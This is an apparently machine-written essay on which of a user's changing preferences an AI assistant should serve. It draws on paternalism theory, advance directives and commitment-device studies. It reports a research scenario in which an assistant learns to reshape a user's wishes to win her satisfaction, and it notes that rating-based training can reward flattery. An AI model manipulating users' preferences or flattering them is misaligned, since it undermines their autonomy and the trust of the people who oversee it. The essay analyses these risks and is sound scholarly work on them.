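# Whose wishes an AI assistant should serve when a person's preferences change: present, future or reflectively endorsed

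## Why changing preferences force a choice of target

Developers generally aim to make AI assistants act on what the person using them wants, which researchers call alignment with human preferences. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on long-term use of AI, points out that a person's larger goals can shift a good deal over months, while the common ways of training and evaluating language models assume that these goals stay fixed. Preferences change as people learn things, get hungry, form habits and grow older, so a request from March can contradict one from May. An assistant that has received both needs some rule for which to follow.

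*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, a woman who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

If the assistant places the order, it serves what Alice wants now and ignores the instruction she wrote for this occasion. If it refuses, it follows the instruction and overrides what she wants now. Doing nothing has the same result as refusing, because no food arrives. A compromise, such as a smaller meal or a half-hour wait, gives some weight to each preference, but someone has to choose the weights. The assistant could sensibly ask whether she is sure, but her answer will reflect what she wants now, so following it serves her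 current wish after a short delay.

The target of assistance is the set of a person's preferences that an assistant should satisfy. Alice's two messages leave the target open, and the assistant must choose one whether it acts or holds back. A change of mind forces this choice when preferences from different times concern the same occasion and no single course of action satisfies them all. Someone who drank tea last year and asks for coffee today doesn't create this conflict, because they had no preference last year about today's drink.

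Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that during training, soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her and supports the habits she had wanted to break. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her original self would be horrified. The comparison with a dispute between two people fails here because a mediator cannot normally turn one neighbour into the other, whereas an assistant may be able to turn the Alice who wants to eat well into one who does not mind eating badly.

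### What counts as a preference

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more. Economists have often inferred preferences from behaviour, an approach known as revealed preference. On this approach, if Alice took the burger when she could have had the salad, she prefers the burger. That suits software, which has little information about a person besides their behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish between Alice's choices, requests, plans and values. Her choice is what she ends up eating, her request is what she types to the assistant, her plan is the diet she has set herself for the coming months, and her values are whatever the diet is for, perhaps her health or being around for her children.

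A person's preferences can conflict within a single afternoon, even if none of them changes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the case of a person who is learning a new subject but keeps requesting direct answers. Both the requests and the wish to learn are sincere. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four coexisting layers that can conflict: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. On this account, Alice's request for fast food need not mean that she has changed her mind about her health. A short-term want may have become stronger than a commitment she still holds.

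Asking people what they prefer does not always reveal a preference they already had. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment more when they heard its results as a survival rate than as a death rate. An assistant that asks Alice whether she wants to "break her diet" may get a different answer from one that asks whether she wants "a night off".

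### The candidate targets

A self, in what follows, is Alice as she is at one time, with the preferences she holds then. The word does not imply that she is several people. Five targets are open to an assistant that has to decide about her dinner:

- Her present wish, which is what she asks for or chooses now. Serving it leaves the decision with the person who will live through the moment, but the wish may be a craving, or something that the assistant talked her into.
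- An earlier instruction, which is a request she made in the past to govern later occasions. It lets her guard against moods that she can foresee, and it can equally lock her into a view that she has since dropped for good reason.
- The self after the interaction, so that the test is whether Alice approves once it is over. People often judge better in hindsight, though an assistant can win this approval by changing Alice instead of helping her.
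- Some combination of what she wants over time. No version of Alice drops out of the count, but her preferences at different times share no obvious scale, and someone has to decide how much tonight's pleasure weighs against next year's regret.
- What she would endorse on reflection, meaning after informed, unhurried and unmanipulated thought. This would screen out hunger, error and pressure, but nobody can observe it, so the assistant or its designers have to estimate it.

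None of these targets is best in every case. Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal objectives, several of them versions of the targets above, and found that each one either allows influence the person would not want or is so cautious that in many settings the assistant may do nothing at all. They do not consider the problem hopeless. People help friends whose wishes change without an agreed theory of how to do it, and mostly manage acceptably. A designer can reasonably hope for the same, which means looking for a default and a set of reasons to depart from it, rather than a formula that is right in every case.

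### Six ways a preference can change

Those reasons depend largely on why the person's request changed. Any of six different histories could have led Alice to send the same second message.

She may have new information. Perhaps her doctor has told her that the diet was a precaution before a test, and that the test came back clear. Her aim is the same, but her belief about what serves it has changed. The assistant should follow the later request because the earlier instruction rested on a fact that no longer holds. If the new information is false, the assistant should tell her so first. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to count such a case as a change in what a person fundamentally wants, but they add that existing methods for learning preferences from feedback do not separate beliefs from tastes, moods and biases.

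Alice may have come to care more about the pleasure of food and less about a strict diet, with no new fact to explain the change. In that case there is no mistake to correct, and her later preference has the better claim unless she meant the old instruction to hold against exactly this kind of change.

Alice's order may be a passing impulse, made because she is tired and hungry, that she will regret by morning. Economists use the term present bias for the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In that case, the argument for following her earlier instruction is much stronger, since she wrote it for evenings like this one. But a passing state can also affect plans. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen had people choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks for a later date, and found that how hungry they were while choosing affected what they picked. If Alice gave her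 instruction straight after a large lunch, she may have misjudged what she was asking of herself.

Alice's desire may be a compulsion. The economist George Loewenstein argues that people act against what they see as their own interest because of "visceral factors", including the cravings of addiction, hunger, moods and pain. An impulse usually fades if the person waits, but a compulsive craving returns, so a half-hour delay will not help much. The person may also reject the craving even while acting on it, so the assistant has to consider whether Alice rejects the desire itself.

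Alice may have grown since she gave the old instruction. Suppose it came from an anxious preoccupation with food, and she has spent a year learning to eat without fear. Ordering the burger is then a small success, and a refusal would set her back. Slower changes of this kind are common. Kanwal and Tran review research in which adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and peer approval, while older people give more priority to close relationships and emotional stability. An instruction given at one stage of life therefore has little authority at the next.

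Finally, the assistant may have caused the change, as in the second half of Alice's story. Her satisfaction is then poor evidence that it served her well, because the assistant produced the satisfaction too. Such change isn't always bad, since people go to a tutor or a therapy chatbot in order to change. Whether it is bad depends on how the assistant brought it about and what Alice would have come to want without it. This history also overlaps with the others. If the assistant told her a true fact about her diet, for example, she has new information and the assistant is its source.

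So the right response to the same message is the food in some of these cases, a refusal or a pause in others, and something more like help with an addiction in one. An assistant that sees only the message cannot tell these cases apart. A longer record of choices does not necessarily help, as Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral Change or Noise?* when they asked people to make the same decisions repeatedly. Participants read about pairs of imaginary kidney patients, each with eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes, and chose who should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which came back in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over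 up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

The reasons for the reversals were much harder to identify than the reversals themselves. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. Their choices fit both explanations. Another 55 participants wavered in their answers while the overall pattern of their decisions stayed much the same, which looks more like noise than any of the six kinds of change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a preference changed, and should collect people's reasons as well.

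That study asked laypeople to make hypothetical moral decisions over a few days, so it is weak evidence about how often someone like Alice reverses a wish about her own life. Her reasons will probably also be hard to infer from her choices, but an assistant, unlike a survey, can ask her. Her explanation will help, although a person with a craving can also come up with a good reason to give in to it.

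### How training on ratings picks a target

Developers can settle which of a person's preferences an assistant serves without ever discussing it, because the training method favors some preferences over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, raters read two or more answers to the same message and mark the one they think better. Developers use these ratings to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a rater would judge any new answer, and they then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly on that prediction. Raters judge each answer after reading it, so their ratings reflect preferences after the interaction, and often those of a rater standing in for the user. Each rating also covers a single answer and doesn't show whether the user was glad of it a month later. Carroll and colleagues therefore place the usual form of this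 training closest to a target of final approval, under which an answer can earn a high rating by flattering the reader or by sounding more authoritative than it should. They present the match as informal, and it depends on simplifying assumptions, for instance that a rater comes to every answer in the same frame of mind. A different procedure would lead to a different target. If developers built a reward model from Alice's own ratings in January and trained her assistant on it for the rest of the year, the assistant would go on serving the preferences she had in January.

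Personalised assistants, which adapt to one user, face this problem too. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, current methods still treat personalisation as a static task, and researchers lack real-world benchmarks for how well it keeps working as a user changes.

### The order of the decision

Someone choosing a target for an assistant, or judging the one it already has, can start where the assistant does, with what the person is asking for now. Setting that request aside requires a reason, which may be an earlier instruction, or signs that the request is an impulse or comes from a desire the person rejects. The assistant's own influence has to be considered next, before any appeal to the person's later approval, because an assistant that has shaped someone's wishes has also shaped their verdict on it. If later approval cannot settle the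 matter alone, the claims of the person's future selves need weighing, which raises the problem of combining preferences from different times. It is harder still to decide what to serve when people are working towards values they do not yet fully hold, or to work out what anyone would endorse on reflection. The last questions are practical ones about which measurable signals deployed assistants use in place of a person's considered judgement, and how to check whether those signals lead them to serve the right preferences.

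## Starting from what the person asks for now

An assistant should do what a person asks when nothing about the request gives it reason to hesitate. Most designers would accept this default for most requests. The reasons for it matter more, because they determine how much it takes to justify setting a request aside. Four arguments support the default, and each fails in different cases.

### Four arguments for the request

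The oldest argument is that people have authority over their own lives. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that others may offer a person advice and even press it on him, but that in matters concerning only himself "he himself is the final judge". On this view Alice doesn't have to show that the burger is good for her. But she had the same authority when she wrote her earlier instruction as she has now, when she is ordering dinner. As Richard Arneson describes this kind of authority in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the present self may choose against what a later self will probably want, but a person can also commit herself in advance, so a past choice can limit a present one. The argument therefore supports following Alice's request over guesses about what she will want next year. It is a much weaker reason to override what she wrote last month, so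 standing instructions need separate treatment.

Mill was also writing about society's power to coerce, and an assistant that declines to order a burger coerces nobody. But paternalism can be milder than coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, by action or omission, without their consent and purely in the belief that it will do them good. Whether a refusal interferes depends on how easily Alice can manage without the assistant. If she can open the delivery app herself, she loses a minute. If the assistant runs her accounts, or a disability makes her rely on it, its refusal determines what she eats.

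A second argument treats the request as evidence of what the person wants. Mill thought that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and he took a voluntary choice as a sign that the person finds the thing desirable, or at least endurable. But other evidence can be stronger. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. The robot performs worse when its model of the person leaves out something they care about or misjudges how rational they are, and the paper suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. Today's assistants can draw on far more information about a person, but they can still lack the one fact that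 explains a request, such as that Alice is ordering fast food because her nephew is coming to dinner.

The third argument is that people can check and correct an assistant more easily when it follows requests. If Alice asks for a burger, she can see whether she got one. If the assistant acts on its own estimate of her deeper interests and brings a salad, she can't tell whether it made a mistake or a judgement about her. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their everyday interactions and uses these inferences to generate actions for them. The paper warns that AI outputs often hide subjective judgements behind authoritative wording, and suggests that users could edit the proposed actions.

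However, according to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), being able to accept or reject what an assistant has made does not give a person control over the action it carries out. Alice might approve a weekly meal plan without noticing that the assistant built it around a goal she has dropped. The argument from checking supports openness more than compliance, since Alice can also check an assistant that refuses and tells her why. It counts most heavily against an assistant that silently does something other than what she asked.

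The last argument is that an assistant that overrides people for their own good may be wrong about what is good for them. Mill considered this the strongest argument against interference. Outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be false and are easily misapplied to a person they hardly know. An assistant can repeat one such error with everyone who uses it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which explores AI designed to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist someone's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing. Until those questions are settled, an assistant that overrides people will in practice apply whatever view of a good life its developer trained into it.

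*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes conversations of about ten to more than 200 exchanges in which the AI gave definitive verdicts on users' spending, dating, careers, gaming and substance use, telling them what they should and must do. Users often adopted these prescriptions as their own standards. But they had repeatedly asked for the AI's permission ("is this okay"), so an assistant that simply did as they asked would have behaved in much the same way. Starting from what a person asks for now therefore has to mean leaving the decision with them. When someone asks for permission, the assistant can give its view and the considerations on each side, and ask what matters to them.

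According to *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), doing what someone asks in an emotionally sensitive conversation may enable harmful behaviour, while overriding them erodes trust and can lead them to leave or find a way around the system. The argument that overriding people is dangerous is therefore strongest where the possible harm is moderate and sensible people disagree about how to live, and weak where the harm is grave and almost anyone would recognise it.

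### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill thinks others may sometimes step in. His best-known case is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill allows a passer-by to seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others may warn him but must then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Mill also accepts warning labels on poisons, because he thinks any buyer would want to know that the product is poisonous.

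Joel Feinberg turned these exceptions into a general test in his 1971 paper on legal paternalism, reprinted in the chapter *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. A person takes a risk fully voluntarily when they know the relevant facts and act without coercion or compulsion. Ignorance, neurotic compulsion, excitement, alcohol and immaturity all make a choice less voluntary, so voluntariness comes in degrees. Feinberg thought a choice that is far from voluntary is as foreign to the person as someone else's choice, and that preventing it does not override them. Philosophers now use "soft paternalism" to mean stepping in only when a harmful choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism means stepping in even when the person has chosen voluntarily, because the choice is bad for them.

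Feinberg illustrated the test with a patient, Mr Roe, who asks Dr Doe for a harmful drug. In one version, Roe denies that the drug will hurt him. He is wrong about a medical fact, so he has not chosen to take a harmful substance, and Feinberg lets the state stop him. In another version, Roe wants the drug because it will hurt him. This is so strange that others may presume his judgement is impaired and hold him back while they check, but they must let him proceed if he convinces an objective panel that his choice is voluntary. In the version Feinberg found most troublesome, Roe knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria followed by a painful death, accepting it is a strong sign that his choice isn't voluntary. If the danger is similar to that of smoking, which many ordinary people accept, the state may inform and discourage Roe but not forbid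 him.

This gives an assistant a fairly clear account of when it may depart from a request. It may correct a factual mistake, or pause to find out whether the person means what they are asking for. It may also hold back when something has seriously impaired the person's judgement and the choice is dangerous. Both conditions must be met, so Feinberg would let a drunk man walk home along a safe road. Arneson reports that Feinberg, in his later book *Harm to Self*, asked whether a choice is "voluntary enough" and set a higher bar for harms that are larger or harder to reverse. Being tired and hungry doesn't disqualify Alice from choosing a burger, but it might disqualify her from selling her flat tonight.

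The account also rules out overriding people on the grounds that they will be grateful later. Arneson's example is young adults who choose to smoke knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. Their expected regret does not make the choice any less voluntary now, so stopping them for the sake of their older selves is hard paternalism.

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and Arneson finds no clear statement from him on how private individuals should treat one another. An assistant's refusal is much milder than a prison sentence, which might justify refusing more often. But an assistant usually has only a few lines of text from which to judge someone's state of mind, and no panel to correct its mistakes, so it should be cautious about refusing.

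Arneson himself rejects the absolute ban on hard paternalism. A law requiring seat belts barely touches a person's control over their life, while a government that dictates their religion takes most of it away, so he thinks it fanatical to forbid both regardless of the benefit. He also doubts that so much should depend on whether a choice is voluntary. Someone who races his car along a foggy road on impulse may be acting entirely in character, and may endorse being that sort of person. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), a handbook chapter, assesses Feinberg's line critically and considers several other ways to draw it. These objections succeed against a rule with no exceptions, and they justify an assistant in refusing to help with a grave and irreversible injury even after someone insists. They do little to justify an assistant managing a competent adult's dinner, where the benefit is small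 and the person's claim to decide is strong.

### When the same person gives different answers

The argument from evidence depends on requests reflecting something reasonably stable, and the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gives reason to doubt that they do. The researchers analysed fewer than a third of the 1,410 people who began, because the rest failed attention checks or dropped out before a third session. The six repeated comparisons ranged from easy, with seven of the eight features favouring the same patient, to hard, with four features favouring each patient. Each comparison appeared twice per session, so people could contradict themselves within a single session.

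People were less consistent when comparisons were hard, when they weighed more features and when they took longer to decide, which suggests that much of the inconsistency came from real difficulty in choosing. The researchers then split the participants by how steady their answers were and how steady the pattern behind those answers was. On both measures, 147 people were steady and 153 were unsteady. The unsteady group weighted the features markedly differently from one session to the next, perhaps because they were revising their views or answering somewhat at random.

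Models trained on the answers were also less accurate for people whose answers were less stable. Keswani and colleagues built two kinds of model from each person's own choices, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled choices. One of the individual models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, which did worse than the individual models in every group. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its predictions for the least stable group grew significantly worse over time in three of four tests.

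Suppose someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, the lowest rate in the study's range, and the assistant knows nothing else about them. A single request then has an 80% chance of reflecting their usual preference. If the assistant asks again on a separate occasion and gets the same answer, the chance rises to about 94%, because the probability that both answers are the usual one is 0.64, while the probability that both are the unusual one is 0.04. Asking twice within a minute would add much less, since the mood or tiredness behind the first answer will probably affect the second.

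Noise in a person's choices makes a request weaker evidence of what they prefer, but they still have the authority to make it. If Alice is torn between soup and a burger and would choose differently tomorrow, tonight's choice is still hers. The study measured difficulty by how close the two options were in a person's own estimated scoring, so the answers that changed most were often those where the person had least to lose, by their own standards, from getting the other option. A close choice can still matter a lot when there are strong reasons on both sides, as there may be for someone deciding whether to leave a job. The assistant then has good reason to ask again on another day.

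Noise in Alice's choices is also a problem for an assistant that overrides her because it has learned what she "really" prefers. It learned this from her earlier choices, and the kidney study found that such predictions are least reliable for the people who change their answers most. Her inconsistency is therefore a better reason to ask her than to trust the assistant's model over her latest answer.

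### Wishes that are mistaken, impulsive or induced

Following the person's current request works best as a default when the person is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A man who jumps from a window expecting to float has made the first kind, and one who jumps because he prizes spontaneity has made the second. An assistant can correct a false belief and then follow whatever the person decides. It can't correct values in the same way, and overriding the person would only replace their values with its own.

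Impulsive requests are harder to handle, because the person may know all the facts. Feinberg counts excitement and impetuousness among the factors that reduce voluntariness, so the default already allows an assistant to slow down when the stakes are high. But neither the message nor a follow-up question reliably shows that a request is impulsive, so an assistant that follows requests will sometimes help people do things they regret. For small, reversible choices, that is acceptable, because the alternative is an assistant that second-guesses every treat.

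The default of following a person's current request is weakest when the wish behind it was induced. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a system can steer someone without saying anything false, by presenting one option as the caring one or by gently repeating a recommendation until it seems like the user's own idea. Firmness and satisfaction don't show that a wish is the person's own, because someone under coercion may state a decision firmly, and someone who has gradually handed over their judgement may be satisfied. The paper proposes looking at how the decision came about, including whether the person had real alternatives, whether the reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed. An assistant that helped to produce the wish is badly placed to judge this or to choose a better wish on the person's behalf. Defenders of the default can still argue that overriding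 the request would add a second influence to the first. The remedy has to come earlier, by limiting and measuring the assistant's effect on people's wishes.

### Clarify, object once, comply

An assistant should ask a clarifying question when a request has two plausible readings that would lead to different actions, or when one of the warning signs below is present. Asking about every request would make the assistant useless. The question should not lean towards an answer. This takes some care, because even reminders and warnings are on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's list of nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that predictably shift what people do.

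If the assistant has a concern, it states it once, as a specific fact or risk that the person may not have considered, and warns again only if it has a new fact to add. This limit is stricter than Mill's view, which let advisers press their advice, or Feinberg's, which wanted the state to keep reminding smokers of the medical facts. But repeating an objection adds no information and makes the choice take more time and patience. Mill thought that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to obtain differed only in degree from banning it. People also tend to react badly when they feel their autonomy is threatened, and *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites evidence that they do so with AI systems.

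The assistant then does what the person asked, and does it properly. Deliberately doing it badly, or attaching a lecture, is a disguised refusal. This procedure doesn't cover requests that would harm other people, because the case for deferring to the person applies only to their own affairs.

Four signs call for more than one question and one concern:

- High stakes, such as a large part of someone's savings, their health or their job.
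- Irreversibility. An assistant can cancel a restaurant booking, but it can't unsend a message that ends a friendship.
- Impaired voluntariness, including intoxication, acute distress, pressure from someone else, or a plain misunderstanding of what the action will do.
- Conflict with a standing instruction that the person wrote for this kind of occasion.

One sign alone usually justifies only asking a more careful question. Competent adults often make large, irreversible decisions, and people make ordinary choices, such as what to order for dinner, while tired. Several signs together justify delaying, suggesting that the person talk to someone else, or, if the likely harm is grave, openly refusing.

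Suppose Alice comes home furious after an argument with her manager and, at eleven at night, tells the assistant to send a resignation letter. The stakes are high, she can't easily take the letter back, and she may be deciding out of anger. The assistant can write the letter in full, point out that nobody is likely to read it before morning, and ask whether she wants it sent now or at eight. If she says she has been planning this for months and wants it sent tonight, the assistant no longer has reason to doubt that the choice is hers, and it should send the letter.

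## When an earlier instruction conflicts with a present wish

When Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, she expected to make such requests. Most past preferences don't come with instructions about later requests. If someone has ordered the vegetarian dish every week and asks for steak today, the old orders are evidence about their taste, but today's order is better evidence. Alice's fast-food order doesn't replace her instruction in the same way, because she gave the instruction with such orders in mind.

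The usual model for such instructions is an episode in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him however much he begs. The social theorist Jon Elster built his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) around the story. For Elster, people bind themselves by changing something outside their own minds now so that they are more likely to act in a certain way later. A firm resolution alone doesn't count. Alice's assistant is in the crew's position, because it has to decide whether her present request is one that her earlier instruction told it to refuse.

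In psychiatry, a patient can use a self-binding directive to agree in advance to treatment they expect to refuse. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, patients can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances they wrote it for. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. But carers may have to enforce one against a patient who, as *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out, is most likely still legally competent.

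### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a harder case than Ulysses in his book *Reasons and Persons*, and Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells it. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in a few years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and treat the man who asks as his corrupted later self. Years later he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

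Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. The wife thinks nobody can release her because the man she promised no longer exists. Parfit (1973) gives this view some support in *Later selves and moral principles*, holding that weak psychological connections between an earlier and a later self can make past commitments less binding. But her view also weakens her position, because if the heir is a different person, the young man gave away land that belonged to someone else.

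Ulysses is under a spell that ends when the ship has passed, but the nobleman is in his right mind and may never thank his wife for following his earlier instruction. He gave that instruction to guard against a real change in his values, and an assistant has least reason to resist that kind of change. The strongest argument for holding him to the instruction is that the peasants would benefit, whereas nobody would benefit in that way from Alice's diet.

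### The dementia debate

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for the earlier self's authority. His *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) argues that we should respect even choices that seem bad for the person making them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejects the popular explanation that people know their own interests best, since we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking.

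His answer gives more weight to a living will, a document in which someone says how doctors should treat them if they lose mental capacity. Most people can't judge what will be good for them in a condition they have never experienced, but they can judge what sort of life they want to have led.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later weakens and asks for one. After an accident, he needs blood to survive and pleads for it. Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone were sure that he would be appalled the next day. But suppose the accident has also deranged the man, and he will recover his reason if he lives. Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would then violate his autonomy, because he is in no condition to change his mind, although in both cases he wants the blood and will regret having had it. Dworkin concludes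 that a past decision stands, even against what a person with dementia now wants, provided they didn't change their mind while still in charge of their own life.

In a later book, *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin applied this to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, who met her as a medical student, thought her one of the happiest people he had known, although she painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order. Dworkin asks us to imagine that she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment in that condition, and he would follow it. As Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, he ranks "critical interests", which a person is worse off for not fulfilling, above "experiential interests" in doing enjoyable things.

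The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten a patient's death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that the duty to protect people living with disabilities also supports limits on such directives.

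In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's view that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. According to the summary of her view in The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025), a person needs only the ability to value, which means caring about something in a lasting and meaningful way, and can have that ability without grasping their life as a whole. A retired teacher who can't recount her career might still care about being useful to the people around her.

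Dworkin's argument is strongest for someone who has temporarily lost the ability to reason and never revoked the instruction while competent. Dresser's is strongest when the patient is plainly content and following the directive would kill them. Jaworska's covers people who can't plan a life but still care about particular things. Alice, tired and hungry on a weekday evening, has lost none of these abilities, so none of the three arguments justifies putting her old instruction above her present wish.

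If the instruction still binds her at all, it does so because she asked the assistant for a service. Holding her to it isn't paternalistic, because she consented in advance. She can withdraw that consent, but she may have agreed that a withdrawal only takes effect in the morning. The assistant does her little harm by keeping to this agreement, provided she can still buy the burger herself. The Witness's doctors can't ask him to wait until morning, because he would be dead by then.

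### Whether people want to be bound

Some people agree to limit their own later choices when they get the chance. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment in which a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount that the client had picked. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, yet 202 clients (28.4%) opened one. Women who were impatient about money today but patient about the same choice six months away were 15.8 percentage points more likely to accept. The effect among men was small and could have been chance.

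After a year, the average savings of people offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group's. The difference was about 81% of their starting balance but was significant only at the 10% level. A third group got the same home visit and set savings goals but could not have the locked account. People offered the lock were 5.6 percentage points more likely than this group to have increased their savings at all, but the difference in average savings was not statistically significant. Half of the locked accounts never held more than the 100-peso opening deposit. The lock seems to have helped a minority of clients a lot and the rest very little.

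Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract with smokers, through the same bank. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. At a surprise test six months after the contracts ended, smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, an increase of about a third in the quit rate.

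However, 66% of the smokers who signed the contract failed to quit and lost their deposits, which suggests that many people who ask to be held to a commitment misjudge whether they can keep it. The money may also not be what helped the others quit. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the bank's deposit collectors, who visited many clients every week.

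The psychiatric evidence concerns what people say they want. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of people with bipolar disorder in the UK. Of 932 respondents, 719 (77%) said it was definitely or probably a good idea for an advance care plan to hold even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Among those who endorsed the idea and gave a reason, 89% described their thinking as distorted when unwell. But 26 of the 65 people who rejected it and explained why said their thinking when unwell was valid.

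Only 5.6% of those invited completed the survey, and the question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. The respondents were also judging plans for severe illness, which is closer to Dworkin's example of the deranged Witness than to Alice at dinner time. Their answers are good evidence that a person can want this kind of help, but they give little support for an assistant enforcing a diet.

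### Terms for taking an instruction back

The bank's clients knew when the lock would open and what the exceptions were before they signed. Alice's instruction has no such terms, so when she gives it, the assistant should ask how long it lasts, how she can cancel it and what overrides it. If they never settled this and she orders a burger, the assistant should remind her of the instruction, ask whether she wants to set it aside, and order the food if she says yes. If they did agree on terms, the assistant should keep to them. The terms below are judgements, since neither Philippine experiment tested a cooling-off period or an assistant.

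Alice should always be able to cancel the instruction herself. The nobleman gave his wife a veto, and the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, preferred naming a trusted person to relying on fixed written instructions, because that person can judge the situation at the time. That makes sense for a patient who can no longer decide. But Alice is a competent adult, and a veto would give a friend power over her, so the friend should have a say only if she wants advice. People may also commit themselves because of pressure from others. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some clients may have wanted the lock to keep savings from their families. An assistant that guards savings for that reason should make sure that a request to unlock them is the account holder's own and not a relative's.

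The delay should be long enough for a mood to pass, but no longer than Alice agreed to. For food, one night is enough. If she cancels a rule at nine in the evening, the assistant can ask her once the next morning whether she still wants to, and drop the rule if she does. It could use the same delay when she sets a rule, since she might set it right after a large lunch. The assistant should be more cautious about binding her at all on larger matters, and it shouldn't hold her to a promise never to leave her husband. According to *Binding Future Selves* (2014), contract law generally enforces promises that people have come to regret, but courts have second-guessed this on matters of great personal significance.

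Friction can be mild. Of the 202 clients who opened a locked account, 167 also paid a small fee for a locked box to save coins in, although it was easy to break open. An assistant could add similarly mild friction by declining to place the order itself and telling Alice that she can still place it. Blocking the delivery app, hiding the way to cancel or arguing with her every evening would go beyond what she asked for.

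An emergency should end the rule at once. The bank released locked savings for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away, but required documents as proof. An assistant shouldn't ask for proof when waiting could cause harm. If Alice has diabetes and her blood sugar drops, she needs a sugary drink immediately. The assistant should set aside a rule against sugar on her word alone, since the only harm if she is lying is that she drinks one milkshake.

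To tell a lapse from a real change of mind, the assistant can ask whether Alice wants an exception to her diet rule tonight or wants to drop the rule. Someone who has lapsed usually still wants the rule, while someone who has changed their mind can often say what is wrong with it, raises it at calm moments too, and still wants it gone the next day. None of these signs is conclusive. Repeated lapses are also ambiguous, because they may mean that Alice finds the diet hard or that it was a bad plan. After several, the assistant should suggest reviewing the rule during the day, when she isn't hungry.

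### Two ways to get it wrong

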